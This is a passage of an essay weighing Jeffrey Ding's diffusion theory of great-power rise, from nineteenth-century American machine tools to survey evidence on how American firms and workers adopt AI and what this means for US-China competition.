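Ding accepts that before 1870 American mechanical engineers trained only through informal apprenticeships. By then, gunmakers, sewing machine makers and toolmakers had been exchanging techniques for decades. The largest figures on schooling come too late to explain the American lead, because the students of 1906 had not begun their careers when that lead emerged, and the count of 126 schools is from 1917.

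Ding argues that industries could have converged much sooner if skilled machinists and engineers had been less scarce. He may be right, but a shortage of engineers also gives people a reason to found engineering schools. Demand for engineers may have led to the schools, which then sped up diffusion. In that case, the schools contributed to diffusion but were not its original cause. The county study partly addresses this problem because its data on engineers come from 1880, well before the industrial growth they are used to explain. However, it does not establish how many of those engineers had trained in a school.

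### Markets, resources and scarce labour

Other differences between the countries could have produced the same result. A large domestic market made single-purpose machines worth buying. Plentiful natural resources made machinery cheaper to build and run, and scarce labour made handwork expensive. The thesis mentions natural resources, immigration and labour relations among the many explanations of British decline, but does not try to judge between them all. In a podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said of the British case that the book asks the narrower question of how technology, if it was the driving force, enabled Britain to lead.

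That is a reasonable limit on the question, but these factors may also explain why technology spread. Expensive labour would have led American firms to use more horsepower per hour worked even if the country had built no engineering schools. Ding's evidence on adoption is therefore stronger than the evidence that skill infrastructure caused it.

One of the two rival explanations Ding examines in detail is military spending on guns with interchangeable parts. Against it, Ding cites research on makers of clocks, axes, typewriters and watches who developed similar methods without public money, and adds that small arms contributed less than 0.3 per cent of the value added in American industry from 1850 to 1940. The research on other manufacturers is good evidence, but the argument from size is weaker because it would also rule out the machine tool industry as an explanation.

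The other rival explanation credits giant corporations. Ding counters it with estimates that mass producers accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of manufacturing's contribution to productivity growth. Firms that worked in batches or to order, as toolmakers did, produced a third of manufacturing value added between 1899 and 1909.

### Three cases and the benefit of hindsight

Three historical cases are not many for a theory of how great powers rise. In his book, Ding also compares a larger group of countries statistically, relating training in software engineering to the spread of computers. This comparison can test whether a broad skill base helps a country adopt a technology, but it can do little to test whether adoption brings economic leadership, because few countries have ever led.

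In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on the book in the journal Asia Policy, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly welcomed the shift of attention from invention to diffusion, but raised several problems. Daniel Drezner objected that the theory works only in retrospect, since nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. Ding replied that researchers can make useful estimates from patents, for example by counting how many classes of technology use the vocabulary associated with an invention.

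Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen found a similar problem with skill infrastructure. They wanted to know beforehand which arrangements would work, so that scholars would not judge institutions good simply because diffusion had succeeded. Ding conceded in his response that the book does not specify these arrangements. He wrote that they still serve to broaden engineering knowledge, though their form has changed from evening lectures to university degrees.

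Ding reports that between the wars Britain had more accredited chemical engineers relative to its population than the United States did, yet chemical processes spread more successfully in American industry. He blames weak links between British colleges and firms. That is plausible, but if links with industry can outweigh a larger supply of engineers, counting students and schools is not enough to test the theory. A test would also need a measure of those links that does not depend on knowing which country succeeded.

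David Kang questioned the definition of leadership, arguing that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because its population was so much smaller. Ding answered that power depends on both economic size and efficiency, and that in the early 1990s Japan reached 71 per cent of American output and about 85 per cent of American output per head. The choice of measure also affects the machine tool case. If leadership is measured by total output, the United States had already passed Britain by 1870, before most of the diffusion that Ding describes.

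Drezner also complained that the theory leaves out politics, including the trade-offs governments face and the groups that win or lose from new technology. Ding agreed that the question needs more work and suggested that support for diffusion may be hard to organise because the benefits of broad engineering training are spread thinly over many industries, while a policy that favours a leading sector benefits a narrower group.

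## What does the machine tool case imply for the adoption of AI?

Rosenberg's toolmakers mostly sold to other engineers. In computing and communications, many buyers have no technical background. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, found that Rosenberg's analysis fits these industries well when the main customer is a technologist, because supplier and customer can treat the problem as purely technical. It fails in commercial markets, where companies have created most of the value in computing. In those markets, knowledge builds up in different places, the supplying industry has a different structure, and firms share their advances to a different degree.

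A company that designs electronic circuits can tell a software supplier exactly what a simulation must calculate, and a program that works for one designer will probably work for the next. But a bank that wants to sell mortgages online first has to decide whom to lend to, what to offer and how its staff will handle applications. No software supplier can work these things out alone, and the bank has good reason to hide its decisions from rivals.

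AI has both kinds of customer. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a 2026 review article by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, reports that programmers adopted AI quickly. In May 2026, 31 per cent of job advertisements in the information sector, which includes software companies, mentioned AI skills, compared with 7 per cent across all sectors. If Bresnahan is right, Rosenberg's account should describe AI for programming much better than AI for selling mortgages.

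### Tasks, suppliers and users

Convergence requires unrelated industries to share tasks, and AI meets this condition easily because it is used for work that insurers and furniture makers both do. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed a US Census Bureau survey of about 117,000 responding businesses in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Among firms that used AI, 52 per cent used it in sales and marketing, 45 per cent in strategy and business development and 41 per cent in information technology. Workers most commonly used it to write and edit, search for information and analyse documents.

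Firms that use AI have less in common than metalworking firms did, though. The same gauge can check a steel part in any factory, but whether a business strategy is good depends on the business. Firms are also least likely to use AI in production, where machine tools were strongest, and in distribution and sourcing.

The supply side differs more. Thomson shows that many kinds of firms invented and sold machine tools, and that the prominent ones always faced new competitors. The leading AI models come from a few laboratories, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A competent builder could copy a milling machine from a catalogue, whereas training a leading model takes computing power that few companies can afford. A supplier with few rivals can keep more of the gains, and in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model this gives customers less reason to innovate. But the laboratories' position is not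 secure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched the leaders at a fraction of the cost.

Companies that adapt AI models to particular jobs resemble Rosenberg's toolmakers more closely than the laboratories that build the models do. Baily and colleagues describe specialised AI agents that make medical appointments and submit insurance claims, and a kit from the chipmaker Nvidia that helps manufacturers build AI into robots. A firm that adapts AI for one hospital can reuse much of the work for another.

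AI itself may undercut these specialists. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's annual survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 32 per cent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. This is the reverse of vertical disintegration. If AI makes custom software cheap enough, firms may build their own, as many manufacturers once built their own machinery, and no supplier would then carry solutions from one firm to another.

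Learning from users has become easier in one respect, because an AI laboratory can study what people type, whereas Brown and Sharpe sent workers to its customers' factories. Anthropic sorted millions of conversations with its Claude model into about 3,500 kinds of work task. Programmers and scientists were heavily over-represented, so the laboratory learns most from the customers who are most like its own staff. It also cannot tell from a conversation whether the work was useful to the user's employer.

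*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* documents that staff sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it. They can take what they learn to their next job, so employers face the same problem as Brown and Sharpe, which trained people who then left.

### Ding on the United States and China

Ding uses this problem to argue for public support for training. In a 2024 interview on the podcast The New Bazaar, *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy*, he said private firms may spend too little on AI training because they fear workers will leave and benefit someone else. He also argued that no country can monopolise innovation in a field as broad as AI, so the lasting advantage will go to the country whose ordinary firms adopt it most widely.

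Ding would therefore fully fund the workforce training provisions of the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. He would also support community colleges as a route into AI engineering, admit more skilled immigrants, and copy a Canadian scheme in which universities and industry jointly pay for student internships. Standards matter because an engineering discipline turns the best practice of a few firms into procedures that others can follow. For example, a company with no AI researchers could use a standard procedure to adapt a language model to its industry.

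Ding argued that invention is a poor guide to later growth. He pointed to the Soviet Union, which by 1970 spent a larger share of its national product on research and development than the United States did. He also cited research in which the number of books published about a technology, a sign that people are learning to use it, predicted long-run productivity growth better than patents or research spending did.

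Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is much better at inventing than at spreading inventions. In the interview he cited China's slower adoption of cloud computing and industrial software. He had also counted 159 universities in the United States and 29 in China with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020–21. China also had less than half as many AI papers co-written by university and industry researchers as the United States.

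These figures are becoming dated, as is the 2018 robot density figure that Ding used elsewhere. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined. In August 2025 China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. The target shows that Chinese leaders now care about diffusion, but it is not evidence of use. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, the historian Victor Seow asked what counts as successful uptake and by whose measure, a good question to ask of any government's adoption target.

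China's factory robots make it hard to maintain that the country is generally bad at spreading technology, but they are weaker evidence against a narrower version of Ding's argument. He compares China with Japan in the 1980s, which had superb manufacturers and a much less productive service sector. AI is so far mainly an office technology, so China could lead in factory robots and still trail in AI. Finding out whether it does would require a Chinese survey that asked ordinary firms the same questions as the American one. In his 2025 reply to the roundtable, Ding still called the United States "well positioned" to win the AI diffusion race. That is plausible, but a count of universities from 2020–21 is weak evidence for it.

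Inventing and adopting are also harder to separate for AI than for a milling machine. Baily and colleagues argue that generative AI may be an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research cheaper. A country with early access to the best models might then invent faster in many other fields. Ding acknowledged a stronger version of this objection, in which AI systems improve their successors and one country gains a sudden, decisive lead. He expected that deploying and monitoring the systems would require people and that diffusion would take decades, but he did not claim to have refuted the objection.

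### How many firms and workers use AI?

The best American figures on AI adoption come from the Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the results as of early December. For workers, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports Gallup polls, and *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 adults.

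| Group in the United States | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Businesses, late 2026 | Use AI in any business function | 25% |
| Computing and publishing businesses, late 2026 | Use AI in any business function | Above 60% |
| Employees, third quarter of 2026 | Use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Employees, third quarter of 2026 | Use AI at work daily | 16% |
| Workers, summer 2026 | Use AI for work at least monthly | 45% |

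The figure for businesses is lower than the figures for workers mainly because most businesses are small, and a shop with three employees counts as much as a bank with 50,000. In the winter of 2025–26, 18 per cent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 per cent of the workforce. McKinsey reported 88 per cent at about the same time, because its respondents come disproportionately from large corporations.

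Business use of AI is rising quickly but unevenly. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) put it at about 18 per cent at the end of 2025, up about seven percentage points in a year and 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. In May 2026 the rate was about 40 per cent in the information sector and 14 per cent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with fewer than 20 employees, it had not changed significantly since December.

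AI has reached a quarter of American businesses much faster than electricity transformed factories, but most of those businesses are nowhere near the equivalent of giving each machine its own motor. A business counts as an AI user if it used AI for anything in the previous two weeks, and 57 per cent of users had brought it into no more than three business functions. The AI figure is therefore not directly comparable with electric motors' 25 per cent share of American factory power in 1909, which measured how much of the work electricity did.

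### Why productivity gains lag behind use

In McKinsey's survey, eight in ten AI users reported higher productivity, but the share of respondents who said AI had contributed to company profits had not changed from a year earlier (ZDNet Korea, 2026). *The companies getting the most from AI* gives that share as 37 per cent (Estrada, 2026).

Part of the explanation is that a few people get most of the benefit. Lazer and colleagues found that a third of workers save at least an hour a week with AI, but the 9 per cent who save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who each work 40 hours a week, nine might save ten hours each, 24 might save three hours each, and the rest might save nothing. The total saving would be 162 hours out of 4,000, or about 4 per cent. If half of that time went into extra work of the same value, output would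 rise by only about 2 per cent, even though a third of the workers could report a clear gain.

Saving time on one task also may not speed up the whole process if a later step holds it up. A salesperson may draft a proposal in one hour instead of five, but the customer gets it hardly any sooner if the legal department takes two weeks to approve it. To speed up the whole sale, the company would have to reorganise the approval process, which no individual user can do. This is consistent with Kemp's findings that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in how much they collaborate.

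Reorganisation is slow and expensive. Baily and colleagues note that the cost of computing was already falling steadily by the end of the 1940s, some fifty years before the surge in productivity that economists attribute to information technology. They also cite Bresnahan's 2024 observation that companies adopted AI mostly where it required the least reorganisation, as in firms that had been digital from the start. Early adoption figures may therefore make the remaining adoption look easier than it will be.

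Rising costs also reduce profits. Kelly (2026), in *A striking finding this year*, lists them among the difficulties that companies reported to McKinsey. Machine learning and other digital tools already contribute to productivity growth, but Baily and colleagues suspect that their effect is waning. Generative AI could therefore add substantially to productivity without raising the national growth rate, because its gains would offset that decline.

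*AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that gains in output per worker are concentrated in a few industries that use AI heavily, and that payrolls in those industries are shrinking. The Census researchers found that firms using AI more broadly also tend to perform better commercially. AI may be helping these firms, or successful firms may have more money to spend on it. By Ding's standard, which is growth across many industries, AI has not yet had the effect he attributes to machine tools.

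### Does adopting AI still take engineers?

Machine tools needed engineers to fit them to each factory's products, but AI takes instructions in plain language and can do some of the engineering itself. Baily and colleagues describe tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can take over whole tasks from programmers, including finding bugs, restructuring code and running tests. These tools read and change the files themselves, whereas earlier assistants only suggested individual lines. Tinkoff and colleagues found that about two in ten organisations, and 31 per cent of the larger ones, were already scaling up their use of coding agents.

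This is a serious challenge to Ding's theory, in which adoption depends on a scarce supply of ordinary engineers. If any firm can buy engineering work by subscription, it matters less how many engineers a country trains. Ding partly conceded this in the podcast, saying that adopting AI may also take creativity and knowledge of the humanities, and might become largely an exercise in communication.

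But software is an unusually favourable case, because a programmer can run the code at once to see whether it works, and most engineering has no such quick test. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, agree that plain language makes AI easier for engineers to use, but stress that their field produces physical things that have to be safe, certified and traceable to someone accountable. If AI designs a brake, an engineer still has to test it and take responsibility for it. One contributor from the engineering software company Dassault Systèmes observes that many current uses are still limited to generating text, images and code.

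The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the speed of diffusion depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, and that it will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, better models do not automatically bring faster adoption. Baily and colleagues studied particular industries and found barriers of this sort, including regulation and high adoption costs. They also found skill shortages, so skilled people are still needed.

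Surveys offer indirect evidence on skills. Lazer and colleagues found that the time AI saves rises steeply with education, income and seniority. That fits Ding's view, but educated and senior people also do more of the writing and analysis that AI speeds up, so the pattern may reflect their jobs more than their skills. A direct test would compare firms of the same size and industry that differ mainly in how many technical staff they employ.

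Other evidence suggests that lack of skill is not the only barrier. *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) cites Gallup data showing that nearly half of the workers who do not use AI have ethical objections or worry about privacy and security. Others fear being replaced or feel unprepared. More engineering courses would help those who feel unprepared, but would do little for workers who think using AI is wrong or do not trust it with a client's records.

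AI seems least able to supply knowledge of a particular business, such as which approvals a company can safely drop or which records it can trust. Machinists needed similar knowledge when they adapted a standard machine to an unfamiliar product. This favours the parts of Ding's programme that place students in firms, such as the Canadian internships, over those that only train more AI engineers.

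In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked whether AI is unlike earlier technologies because it replaces workers at an accelerating rate, so that its self-replication drives diffusion. If so, a country might not need a broad base of skilled people. American firms reported little sign of this in the winter of 2025–26. Two-thirds of those using AI said that it only assisted with tasks, and 2 per cent of firms had cut jobs because of it. But job cuts were more common among the firms furthest along in adopting AI, those that had spread it across more functions and invested more in it.
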